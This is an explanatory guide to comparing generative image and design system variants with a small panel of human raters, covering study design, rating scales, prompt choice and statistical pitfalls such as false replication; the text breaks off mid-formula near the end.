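# How to Compare Variants of a Generative System with a Small Panel of Human Raters

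## What does a rater study of system variants measure?

A generative system for images or designs takes a text prompt and produces a picture, a poster, or a room layout. Teams that build such systems usually choose between several versions, called variants: the full system, the same system with one component removed, and an older or simpler system as a baseline. To learn which variant people judge best, the team gives all of them the same prompts, shows the outputs to a panel of raters, and asks for a score on one criterion, such as how well the image matches the prompt.

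A rater study records how particular people judged particular outputs on one criterion. The team wants to know whether other people would tend to judge other outputs of the same variants the same way. Statistical tests help assess how safely the team can draw that conclusion. With only a dozen raters, it often can't do so safely.

### Why ask people at all?

Automatic scores cost less than human raters and give the same result every time. For years, the most popular one for images was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers, and FID measures how far the numbers for a batch of generated images are from those for a batch of real ones. A low FID means the two batches are similar.

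Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, checked this score against human ratings. They used four models to generate images from 1,000 captions and collected three ratings per image of how real it looked, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Image model | Mean rating (higher is better) | Raters' rank | FID (lower is better) | FID rank |
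|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 1 | 32.19 | 2 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2 | 39.80 | 4 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3 | 29.57 | 1 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 4 | 34.46 | 3 |

CogView2 had the best FID of the four systems and GLIDE the worst, but the raters ranked CogView2 third and GLIDE second. CogView2's images had more artefacts than Stable Diffusion's, in the form of irregular textures that FID does not capture. CLIPScore, an automatic estimate of how well an image fits its caption, also disagreed with the raters. It was lower for real photographs with their own captions (0.76) than for Stable Diffusion (0.78) or LAFITE (0.82), although the raters thought the photographs fitted best. LAFITE's high score was partly due to its training objective, which included CLIP, the model that CLIPScore is based on.

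Asking people solves this only if the study is done carefully, and readers often could not tell whether it was. Otani and colleagues also surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, mostly from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen relied on automatic scores alone. Of the 20 that used human evaluation, 18 gave the number of outputs, four gave the number of ratings per output, and none reported how much the raters agreed. Without the number of ratings and the level of agreement, readers can't distinguish a firm shared preference from the whim of one or two people.

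Automatic judges have improved greatly since then. Most are now vision-language models, AI systems that take an image and a written question. They come close to a human panel when ranking whole systems. In *UniGenBench++*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had five annotators check 1,200 requirements in images from ten models. The resulting ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean the same order. On single judgements, Gemini agreed with the human majority 86% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.6 did so 87% of the time. A human annotator agreed with the majority of the other four 95% of the time.

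Variants of one system are harder to judge because their outputs tend to look alike. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on pairs of images for which people had a clear preference, after discarding the pairs that nearly all AI judges found easy. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, picked the preferred image in 80% of pairs from different models and 70% of pairs from the same model, where guessing would give 50% in either case. AI judges also seldom declare a draw. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of the values that images express, the human majority answered "about the same" for 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority of three AI judges did so for five. A team that relied on such a judge could easily pick a winner between variants that people rate about the same.

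In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked six AI judges which output was best on a named criterion, then which was better overall. The judges kept 86–97% of their accuracy without the criterion, so their answers had depended very little on it. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports that an AI judge was a reasonable stand-in for people on prompt relevance and aesthetics but too forgiving of unreadable text and misaligned layouts. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports a new form of the CLIPScore problem, in which judges from two model families both overrated images that an AI judge had selected. A team that has tuned or filtered a variant with an AI judge therefore has a particular reason to ask people.

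### The same raters for every variant

In a between-rater design, each person scores the outputs of only one variant, so three variants need three groups of raters. In a within-rater design, every person scores all three. The main reason to use a within-rater design, according to the University of Groningen's textbook chapter *Experimental Design*, is that the same people are in every condition, so their personal differences cannot favour one condition over another. MacKenzie notes in *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* that someone meticulous or reckless, for example, will probably be so throughout.

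When each rater scores every variant, a strict rater who almost never gives a 5 lowers all the variants' scores by a similar amount, so the differences between them remain.

Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives a formula for what this saves when there are two variants:

$$N_W = \frac{N_B\,(1-\rho)}{2}$$

Here $N_B$ is the total number of people that a between-rater design needs, $N_W$ is the number that a within-rater design needs for the same chance of detecting the difference, and $\rho$ is the correlation between people's scores for the two variants. The correlation is near 1 if people who score one variant high also score the other high, and 0 if the two scores are unrelated. The formula divides by two because each person supplies two scores. The factor $1-\rho$ accounts for the strictness and generosity that cancel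 out when each person's two scores are compared. If a between-rater design needs 128 people, a within-rater design needs 64 with no correlation and about 19 with a correlation of 0.7. These numbers are a rough guide because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, and ratings from 1 to 5 are not normally distributed.

Raters in a within-subjects study see every variant, so they may tire, improve with practice, or mark down an average image because an excellent one came just before it. They may also guess what the experimenters hope to find. For such reasons the University of Groningen chapter recommends between-subjects designs wherever possible, while MacKenzie generally prefers within-subjects designs. For a small panel, within-subjects is fairly clearly the better choice, because splitting twelve raters among three variants leaves only four per variant, and a single harsh rater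 would then be a quarter of a group. MacKenzie's main exception is for tasks whose skills interfere with each other, such as typing on two different keyboard layouts, and this is unlikely to apply to looking at pictures.

### The running example

The worked calculations all use one small, invented data set in which twelve raters score three variants. A is the full system, B is the system with one component removed, and C is a baseline. Twelve is a common panel size. For example, *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) recruited twelve people to rate 30 generated images.

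Each rater scores each variant's outputs for nine prompts on one criterion, from 1 to 5. Each number in the table is the median (middle) of one rater's nine scores for one variant.

| Rater | A (full system) | B (one component removed) | C (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
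| 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 11 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Mean** | **4.33** | **3.50** | **2.92** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.65** | **1.09** | **0.67** |

The standard deviation describes how widely the scores scatter around their mean. For A, take each rater's distance from 4.33, square it and add up the twelve squares, which gives 4.67. Divide by 11, one less than the number of raters, and take the square root: 0.65. For B the squares add up to 13, and the result is 1.09. (Means and standard deviations both treat the steps of the scale as equal, which ordinal ratings do not guarantee.)

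The table also shows how a between-rater design could make a difference between raters look like a difference between variants. Rater 11 is strict and rater 6 is generous. If rater 11 had scored only A and rater 6 only B, B would have scored two points higher, 5 to 3. In fact, rater 11 scored A one point higher than B and rater 6 scored B one point higher than A, so their preferences cancel out. Over the whole panel, though, the correlation between the scores for A and B is only 0.26. By Lakens's formula, these twelve raters are equivalent to about 32 in separate groups, and most of that gain comes from each person scoring both variants rather than from the correlation.

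### What the statistical terms mean

A different dozen raters would have produced a different table. Statistical tests deal with this kind of chance variation, but people often misread their results. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 separate mistakes.

A test usually starts from a **null hypothesis**, the assumption that there is no effect. In a rater study of system variants, this means that people judge the variants alike. The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. One of those other assumptions is that nobody chose the analysis because it gave a small p-value. Because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that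 the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true.

Researchers commonly fix a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and call a result significant if the p-value is no higher. With that cut-off, a sound test will still give a significant result up to about one time in 20 when there is no real difference. Such a result is a **false positive**. **Power** is the probability, before the study begins, that the test will give a significant result if a difference of a stated size exists. Planners often aim for 80%. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies of the same real difference each have 80% power, both will detect it only 64% of the time. Another 32% of the time, one study will detect it and the other won't, which readers may mistake for a contradiction.

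Small panels often have low statistical power, so even a large difference between two variants can fail to reach significance. A p-value above 0.05 from twelve raters is therefore weak evidence that the variants are equally good.

An **effect size** measures how big a difference is. The simplest is the difference in rating points, which here is 0.83 in A's favour. A standardised effect size divides that difference by a standard deviation. In a within-rater design, the natural choice is the standard deviation of the raters' own differences. Subtracting B from A for each rater gives twelve differences with a standard deviation of 1.11, so the standardised effect size is 0.83 / 1.11 = 0.75.

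A **confidence interval** is a range around the measured effect size. The usual 95% interval contains every effect size that a test with a cut-off of 0.05 would not reject. If researchers calculated such intervals in a long series of valid studies, 95% of them would contain the true effect, but this does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Suppose a study put one variant half a point ahead, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.2. Those data are compatible with no difference and with a difference of more than a full point on the scale. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that people who see confidence intervals are less likely to state flatly that an effect does or does not exist. Many still overstate how certain the interval is.

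The scores in the running example suggest two conclusions, but each rests so far on two numbers from one table, with no estimate of how much those numbers would change with twelve other raters. The first is that A beats B, 4.33 to 3.50, so the removed component was useful. The second is that B divides opinion more than A, since its standard deviation is 1.09 against 0.65 and its scores run from 2 to 5 while A's run from 3 to 5.

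## What should raters be asked, and on what scale?

"Which variant is better?" is a poor question for a panel because raters can mean different things by "better". One may look for spelling mistakes and another for a striking picture. If they disagree, the team can't tell whether the raters saw the posters differently or answered different questions. It is safer to ask about a criterion, which is a single quality described in words that every rater can apply.

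The criterion should also fit what the team set out to change. *DesignAsCode* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes posters and other designs as web-page code. The paper compares it with a variant that used a simpler data format, and an AI judge scored the text, images, layout and colour of the designs out of 100. With the simpler format, the average score fell from 74 to 55 for text and from 68 to 54 for colour, but only from 66 to 64 for images. A team that asked only about the images would have concluded that the format hardly mattered.

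### Criteria for photographs and designs

Two criteria cover most of what teams want to know about generated photographs. Otani and colleagues call them fidelity (how much the image looks like a real photograph) and alignment (how well it matches the text prompt).

Realism matters much less for a poster, which may contain no photograph. A poster has to tell people something, so most of its criteria concern whether they can read and use it.

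| Output | Criterion | Question for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Realism | How much does this look like a photograph taken with a camera? |
| Photograph | Match to prompt | How much of what the prompt describes does the picture show? |
| Design | Match to brief | How much of what the brief asks for does the design contain? |
| Design | Legibility | How easily can you read all the text? |
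| Design | Hierarchy | How quickly do you find the most important information? |
| Design | Visual coherence | How well do the pictures, colours and lettering fit together? |
| Design | Originality | How different is this from other designs you have seen for the same purpose? |

Evaluators can easily combine two qualities in one question, by accident or to save time. Liu and colleagues asked 20 people with design experience to rank designs from six systems, and merged four qualities into two criteria to spare the raters effort. "Structure rationality" covered readable text and orderly layout, and "visual aesthetics" covered image quality and colour harmony. On a larger set of designs, an AI judge scored images and colour separately. OpenCOLE, one of the systems, scored well above GPT-5 on images (65 to 41) but below it on colour (54 to 65). A rater comparing these two systems on "visual aesthetics"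 must decide how to weigh colour against image quality, and each rater may decide differently.

Raters agree more about some qualities than others. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals scored AI-generated landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability (whether a professional could use the output) and visual appeal. They agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal. Nearly everyone objects to illegible text, for example, but rankings of technically competent outputs depended more on personal taste.

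A small panel will usually give clearer answers on criteria that raters can check against the brief. If the variants differ mainly in style, though, the team has to ask about style, and low agreement may then reflect real differences in taste rather than careless rating.

### Why criteria need separate scores

A rater who loves the colours of a poster may score its legibility higher than it deserves. Psychologists call this the halo effect. A variant can therefore seem to win on three criteria when all three scores reflect one first impression.

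Halo effects are hard to prove from ratings alone. When the professionals in the study by Hopkins and colleagues judged nearly finished work, their scores for usability and visual appeal had a correlation of 0.82. This could be a halo effect, or attractive designs could really be more usable. The professionals did sometimes distinguish between criteria. Among nearly finished advertising images, those from Gemini 3 and Seedream 4.5 scored almost the same for prompt adherence (4.03 and 4.00), but Seedream's scored much higher for visual appeal (3.90 versus 2.97).

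Clear instructions about what to ignore should help. Otani and colleagues showed raters a picture of a man on a bicycle with a friend riding on the back. Some shapes and textures were irregular, but they told raters that the picture matched its caption exactly because all the important content was easy to identify. Raters were to mark it down only for fidelity. Hopkins and colleagues put each criterion on its own screen. A team can go further by having raters score every output on one criterion before learning the next, although raters then have to look at every output twice.

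Adding the criteria up into a total creates a different problem. In the main study by Otani and colleagues, GLIDE and LAFITE had almost the same total:

| Image model | Fidelity | Alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 | 5.52 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 | 5.50 |

GLIDE's images looked more realistic and LAFITE's matched their captions better, so the choice between them depends on what the images are for. The total score doesn't show this difference, and it gives a point of realism the same weight as a point of alignment, which the team may not have intended.

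Each extra criterion gives the raters more work and adds another set of tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. Two or three criteria are probably enough for a small study, and the team should name one of them as the main criterion in advance.

### A test of vague and specific wording

Before their main study, Otani and colleagues tested how much the wording of a question matters. They took 200 caption-image pairs, half with real photographs and half with images from Stable Diffusion. Online workers rated the pairs for alignment and fidelity, using one of two sets of questions.

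One set used typical five-point Likert labels and general questions about image quality. The other was more specific. Its alignment labels described the amount of mismatch, such as "Has a few minor discrepancies", and its fidelity question was whether the image looked AI-generated or real.

Otani and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

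| Criterion | Alpha with general wording | Alpha with specific wording |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Fidelity | 0.18 | 0.39 |

(The paper's text lists alignment first for the general wording and fidelity first for the specific wording, so the figures are easy to swap. Its table of results confirms that 0.39 belongs to fidelity.)

Agreement rose on both criteria, but the result for fidelity is harder to interpret. The new question asked about something different, and half of the images were real photographs, so raters may have found "AI-generated or real?" easier to agree on than "how good?". The result for alignment is a better test of wording because both versions asked about the match between image and caption, although an alpha of 0.26 is still low.

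The choice of raters mattered at least as much as the wording. Otani and colleagues repeated the specific questions with differently screened groups of workers. When workers only had to be adults with a good record on the platform, alpha was 0.11 for fidelity and 0.10 for alignment. Limiting the group to English-speaking countries raised these to the 0.39 and 0.26 in the table. Adding a short test of basic skills raised alignment to 0.40 but left fidelity about the same, at 0.37. Workers with the platform's "Masters" award, which recognises good performance, reached 0.53 and 0.44.

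The least-screened group also worked fastest and gave the generated images a mean fidelity score of 3.81, while the other groups' means were between 2.65 and 2.83. Careless or confused raters can therefore change the scores as well as the agreement between raters. A team with a dozen raters can check that each one understands the question by having them score a few practice outputs that it leaves out of the study.

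### How many points, and which labels?

A scale with very few points produces many ties. ImagenHub's *Human Evaluation*, a set of guidelines for rating generated images, uses only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), though it defines them well. For example, an image gets 0 for perceptual quality if obvious distortions make its objects unrecognisable, and 0.5 if it has minor artefacts or looks unnatural but the objects are still recognisable. For matching a text prompt, however, an image gets 1 if it follows most of the prompt. Most outputs of a good current generator would probably earn that, so the scale could not separate variants of that generator.

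Most of the evidence on how many points a scale should have comes from psychological questionnaires and usually concerns reliability, which is how free the answers are from random error. According to *How do questionnaires measure?*, from the Czech psychology institute INPSY, reliability generally rises as the number of options goes from two to about six, then stays level. *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow up to be Visual Analog Scales* (Sun, 2025) found in simulations that reliability levelled off somewhere between four and ten options. Reliability fell if people made larger errors when they had more options. Replacing the options with a continuous line, on which people can mark any point, could reduce it drastically.

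Five points are therefore a reasonable choice, as are seven. The main argument for five is that it is hard to write seven descriptions that raters can tell apart.

Many researchers label only the two ends of the scale, such as "worst" and "best", so each rater has to guess what a 2 means. Otani and colleagues criticise this as a common mistake. The evidence for labelling every point is positive but fairly weak. MeasuringU's *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?* discusses a 2004 study by Weng, in which people who answered the same questions twice tended to be more consistent if every option had a label. Weng concluded that the results only partly supported full labelling.

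*Should I label all scale points or just the end points* cites a meta-analysis that found no significant effect of labels on validity (whether a question measures what it should). But full labels do seem to make answers less sensitive to irrelevant design features. In one set of web surveys, the colour of the scale's shading influenced people's answers unless every point had a label. Labels take little effort to add, so a team has little reason to leave them out.

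A scale with an odd number of points has a midpoint. *Response Options*, a researcher's notes on survey design, recommends keeping the midpoint if people may hold a moderate view. This applies to posters, since many are mediocre. The midpoint's label should describe that middle level, because raters who have no idea what to answer may also choose a word like "neutral". The same notes mention an alternative that did better than a seven-point scale in earlier research, which first asks whether the answer lies in the middle or to one side, and then how far. For most posters this means two questions instead of one, which is a lot for someone rating dozens.

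Raters who can't answer need a separate option. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added "Unsure" to a five-point scale for unclear prompts. It is hard, for example, to check an image against "stunning city 4k, hyper detailed photograph". They removed the unsure answers before comparing the image models. They did not test the scale without this option, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

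The option to skip loses little data if each rater sees several outputs per variant. In the running example, a rater who skips one of nine posters still leaves eight scores for the median. If several raters skip the same prompt, the prompt is probably unclear.

### A criterion written out in full

A team that wants to know how well its poster generator follows instructions could give raters this question:

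**How well does the content of this poster match the brief?** Judge only the content, not how attractive the poster is. The essential details are what the event is, when it is and where. Everything else the brief asks for is a minor detail.

| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 5 | Everything in the brief is there and correct |
| 4 | All essential details are correct, but one minor detail is missing or wrong |
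| 3 | All essential details are correct, but two or more minor details are missing or wrong |
| 2 | One essential detail is missing or wrong |
| 1 | Two or more essential details are missing or wrong |
| No score | Cannot judge, because the brief is unclear or the poster did not load |

Suppose the brief asks for a poster for a jazz concert with free entry in the town park on 14 June, in blue and gold, with a picture of a saxophone. A dull poster that includes all of this gets a 5. A beautiful one that gives the date as 15 June gets a 2. A red one that does not mention free entry gets a 3.

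Every possible poster fits exactly one label, so two careful raters should usually give the same score. The scores are still ordinal, because the steps between them are not equally serious. A drop from 3 to 2 can mean that the audience comes on the wrong day, while a drop from 5 to 4 may mean only that the poster has the wrong shade of blue.

Raters can't score a criterion by counting mistakes when it is a matter of taste, such as visual coherence. The labels for visual coherence could instead run from "nothing looks out of place" to "the parts look as if they come from different posters". Before the study starts, the team should ask two or three people outside the panel to score a few posters and explain their scores. If they interpret the same label differently, the team should rewrite it.

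### Scoring, ranking and choosing

Raters don't have to give scores. They can also rank all the outputs for a prompt, or choose the better of two. Among the 20 text-to-image papers with human evaluation that Otani and colleagues surveyed, ten had raters choose the best output, nine had them rank several outputs, and only three used a numeric scale. (Some papers used more than one method.)

Otani and colleagues nevertheless argue for scores. They accept that comparing outputs is usually easier and more consistent than scoring them. But a comparison shows only which output is better, and an image can win because its rival is weak. Comparisons from different studies are also hard to combine unless every study includes the same baseline, and baselines go out of date quickly.

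The last point matters less to a team comparing its own variants in one study, but the problem of the weak rival still applies. If A beats B and C in every comparison, A's posters could be excellent or just less bad than the others, and the team may need to know which before it releases anything.

*Comparison of Four Subjective Methods for Image Quality Assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) tested four ways of rating images. People scored one image alone, scored it alongside a reference image, chose the better of two images, or said how much better one was than the other. Choosing the better image gave the most accurate results and, with a moderate number of versions to compare, took the least time.

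A likely reason, given in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021), is that a choice does not depend on how a rater interprets a category such as "good" or "fair". *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (2023) adds that choices measure small differences more accurately. But much of this research concerns distorted copies of the same picture. Two variants of a generator usually produce different pictures, and raters may have to weigh a better face in one against a better background in the other.

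Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, directly compared scoring with choosing. Eight people answered three kinds of questions about how well captions described images, ten of each kind. To measure agreement on the scores, Minni and colleagues turned each person's scores into choices, so giving one item a 4 and another a 2 counted as choosing the first. They left out pairs with equal scores.

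| Task | Average agreement between two raters | Average seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Score one caption from 1 to 5 | 85% | 10.2 |
| Choose which of two images has the better-fitting caption | 95% | 9.5 |
| Choose the better of two captions for one image | 90% | 9.5 |

Choosing did better than scoring, but the comparison was not quite fair. The three tasks used different items, and many of the choices were easy. In earlier ratings on a five-point scale, the two options differed by an average of 2.6 points in the two-image task and 1.2 points in the one-image task. Raters agreed less when the options were closer, and variants of one system may be closer still. Choosing also saved little time, perhaps because raters had to read two captions for every choice. Minni and colleagues cite a study of paintings in which choosing took 10 seconds and scoring took 27.

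Wiles and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a much larger study, with 40 raters and about 108,000 answers. When raters chose between two images, alpha averaged 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on another. When they gave five-point scores, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.78, depending on the image model and the prompts, and exceeded 0.5 in seven of eight cases. Alpha was highest overall, from 0.66 to 0.82, when raters marked whether each word of the prompt matched the image, which took about 30 seconds longer per image than giving a score.

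Agreement on scores is measured across all the prompts, so it rises whenever raters can tell an obvious failure from an obvious success. In a choice, both images come from the same prompt and may be about equally good, so these figures don't show that people choose carelessly. A fair test would have the same raters score and choose between the same outputs, then check which method ranks the variants more repeatably.

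Hopkins and colleagues used both methods on the same outputs. For each prompt, the professionals saw every pair of outputs from four models and chose the one they preferred, with no criterion given. They then scored the outputs on the three criteria. Their preferences and scores were closely related. At the last stage of work, outputs that scored 5 for usability finished in the top two 84% of the time, compared with 10% for those that scored 1.

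Each method also added information. Among early-stage advertising images, those from GPT Image 1.5 won 58% of their comparisons, more than any other model's. They scored highest of all the models' images on prompt adherence (3.50) but lowest on visual appeal (2.93), which gives a developer something specific to improve. For nearly finished landing pages, all four models had mean scores between 3.9 and 4.4, yet Claude Opus 4.6 won 60% of its comparisons. The comparisons may have revealed a preference that the scores missed, but with only about five evaluators for each kind of work, this lead could also be due to chance.

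Ranking gives a full order in one answer, but not the size of the gaps. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the 20 raters ranked six outputs from best (1) to worst (6) for each of ten prompts. DesignAsCode had the best average rank on both criteria (1.92 for structure and 2.03 for aesthetics). OpenCOLE came second for aesthetics (2.44) but fifth for structure (3.91). These ranks show that raters usually preferred DesignAsCode, but not whether they thought its designs were good enough to print.

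### Which format suits a dozen raters?

The number of variants limits the options. With $k$ variants, each prompt requires $k$ scores, but comparing every pair requires

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

choices. Three variants need three scores or three choices per prompt, so with nine prompts each rater gives 27 answers either way. Six variants need 54 scores or 135 choices. Ranking needs only nine answers even then, but each answer means comparing six posters at once.

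Scoring is the best default for most small studies. It shows whether the outputs are good as well as which are better, it works with more than three variants, and it lets the team check whether B divides opinion more than A. Its weakness is that raters may give similar variants the same score. In the running example, five of the twelve raters (2, 4, 6, 10 and 11) have a tie between two variants.

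Asking raters to choose between outputs is more attractive when there are two or three variants, their outputs look alike, and the team only needs to pick one. The team must then decide whether to allow "no difference" as an answer. If it forces a choice, raters who see no difference will guess, which adds noise to the results. If it allows ties, it learns how often raters can see a difference at all, which may be the more useful finding for a component that is expensive to run.

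Ranking works well for three or four posters that fit on one screen, but poorly for long videos or documents, because raters would have to remember all of them. The Friedman test suits rankings because it converts each rater's scores to ranks anyway.

A team can also combine two formats. In the running example, each rater could score the 27 posters for match to the brief, then look again at the three posters for each prompt and choose a favourite, which adds only nine answers. Raters should first answer the question that matters most to the team, because their first answer may influence the second.

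## Which outputs should be shown, and what counts as one observation?

The choice of prompts can change which variant scores higher. Otani and colleagues tested four image models on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts with long texts, rare words and misspellings. GLIDE had the lowest alignment score on the COCO captions but the second highest on DrawBench, although its DrawBench lead over CogView2 and LAFITE was too small to be significant. Which result is more relevant to a team depends on the prompts its users type.

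### Prompts from the intended use

The best source of prompts is usually real user requests. The team can remove duplicates and unusable entries, sort the rest by type, and draw at random from each type in proportion to how common it is. If the product has no users yet, potential users can write prompts before anyone has seen an output. The team should leave out any prompts that the developers used to tune a variant, because that variant would have an advantage on them.

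A benchmark is usually designed to cover many kinds of request rather than to match how often users make them. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 669 prompts, covering five harmful functions and ten areas of risk, to test whether image generators produce pictures that help people do harm, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. The prompts don't reflect how often people make such requests, so the results can't show how common the problem is in practice. Similarly, a set with equal numbers of concert, sale and lecture posters is good for finding a variant's weak spots, but the average score on it will mislead if most users want concert posters.

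Every variant should get the same prompts. A difficult prompt then lowers every variant's scores, as a strict rater does, and the differences between variants remain.

### Seeds, failures and file formats

An image generator typically starts from random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. The same prompt with a new seed gives a different picture, so someone has to decide which picture the raters see. Suppose variants A and B are identical, and each output has a 50% chance of being good. If a developer picks the best of four outputs for A and the first output for B, raters will see a good poster from A 94% of the time and from B 50% of the time.

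The team can avoid hand-picking outputs by generating one per prompt and variant, using seed 1 for the first prompt, seed 2 for the second, and so on. Otani and colleagues also showed their raters unscreened outputs. If the real product offers four posters and the user picks one, selection is part of what the team is testing. Each variant should then get four attempts, and the same person or program should choose one without knowing which variant made them.

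The rule must also cover failures. If the program crashes, the team can rerun the same seed. If a variant refuses a prompt or returns a blank page, the team should count the failure and report it separately. Zhu and colleagues did this with refusals and technical failures, and never entered a missing image as a low score.

Counting failures separately from scores can, however, raise a variant's average when it fails on hard prompts. Suppose A averages 4.0 on six easy briefs and 2.0 on three hard ones, which makes 3.33 overall. C averages 3.5 on the easy briefs and produces nothing for the hard ones, so its overall average is higher than A's because the hard briefs are left out. To avoid this, the team should compare scores only on prompts for which every variant produced an output, and report the failure rates next to them.

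Outputs should also have the same size, file format and compression. In their survey of earlier papers, Otani and colleagues found one that showed all images at 256 × 256 pixels and two that mixed resolutions for different models. Raters in those two studies may have preferred a model partly because its images were sharper. Sharpening, enlargement and colour correction should likewise be applied to all variants or to none, unless that step is the component being tested.

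### Better on these prompts, or on prompts of this kind?

A study with nine prompts can support the claim that people prefer A's posters for those nine prompts, or that they would prefer A's posters for similar prompts, including ones not yet written. The team almost always wants to make the broader claim, which needs enough prompts as well as enough raters.

Otani and colleagues tested how many prompts their own study needed. They had ratings for 1,000 COCO captions, so they could draw a smaller number at random, recalculate each model's average, and repeat this 500 times. With few captions, the ranges of likely averages overlapped heavily, and the order of the models could change with the draw. They concluded that comparing these four models took more than 100 prompts for a consistent order. (Elsewhere the paper gives a figure of more than 500 for the same experiment, so only the rough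 scale is safe to use.)

That number comes from 2022 models and does not transfer directly to current ones, but nine prompts are very few for either. Newer generators fail less often, which may make their scores steadier from prompt to prompt. But variants of one system tend to differ less, and halving the difference between two variants roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it.

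In a second experiment, Otani and colleagues varied the number of ratings per image. They took 13 captions, each with a real photograph and a Stable Diffusion image, and collected 60 ratings of every picture. They then drew a few ratings at random, again 500 times. With few ratings, the Stable Diffusion images sometimes appeared to match the captions better than the real photographs did, although the photographs matched better in the full data.

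Otani and colleagues made this a hard test by choosing captions on which three earlier raters disagreed. For some pictures the 60 ratings formed several clusters, so the average described a view that few people held. They suggest treating a lead of more than half a point as a cautious threshold when ratings are scarce. This rule of thumb comes from one data set and can't replace a statistical test.

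### Why 324 scores are not 324 observations

In the running example, 12 raters score nine posters from each of three variants, which gives 324 scores. Putting all of them into a test treats repeated answers from the same person as if they came from different people, a mistake called false replication.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain the problem with an invented trial of cat food in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. For 28 days, an expert serves seven cats two recipes a day, one in the morning and the other in the evening, alternating the order. The cats eat an average of 93 grams of one recipe and 107 grams of the other, and a simple test on the 56 meals gives a p-value of 0.09. Another month of meals would show more precisely what those seven cats like, but very little about other cats.

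In one of their human evaluations, Zhu and colleagues avoid counting each rating as an independent observation. Five raters scored both versions in 100 pairs, each consisting of an image and a text version of the same request. They describe the resulting 1,000 ratings as 100 pairs and five raters "rather than 1,000 independent experimental units".

Medical researchers face the same problem when they study patients from the same clinic. If they ignore the clinics, according to Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, their confidence intervals are generally too narrow and their p-values too small. The usual correction is the **design effect**, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives for groups of students:

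$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

In a rater study, $m$ is the number of judgements per rater and $r$ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative.

Suppose 12 raters make 20 judgements each, and judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 240 judgements provide as much information as 240 / 4.8 = 50 independent ones. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* explains that the standard error, which determines the width of a confidence interval, grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect. That factor is about 2.2 here, so a confidence interval calculated as if all 240 judgements were independent would be less than half as wide as it should be.

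| Raters | Judgements per rater | Total | Worth (if r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 108 | 42 |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 50 |
| 13 | 20 | 260 | 54 |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 55 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 58 |

Doubling the work of all 12 raters, from 20 judgements to 40, adds about as much information as recruiting one more person for 20. However many judgements they make, 12 raters can never be worth more than 12 / 0.2 = 60. (These figures only concern the step from these raters to other people. More prompts also help with the step to other prompts.)

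### The correlation that matters

For a comparison of A and B, one judgement is the difference between a rater's scores for A and B on the same prompt, and $r$ in this formula is the correlation between those differences. The correlation between raw scores is the wrong one to use because differences in leniency can make it large, even though they cancel out in a within-rater design.

Barr and colleagues make the same distinction for cats. Some cats eat more at every meal, which does not favour either recipe. Others prefer one recipe, and a trial that happens to include several such cats can make that recipe look better than it is.

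In a rater study, $r$ therefore measures how stable each person's preference between variants is:

$$r = \frac{\text{variance of preferences between raters}}{\text{variance of preferences between raters} + \text{remaining variance}}$$

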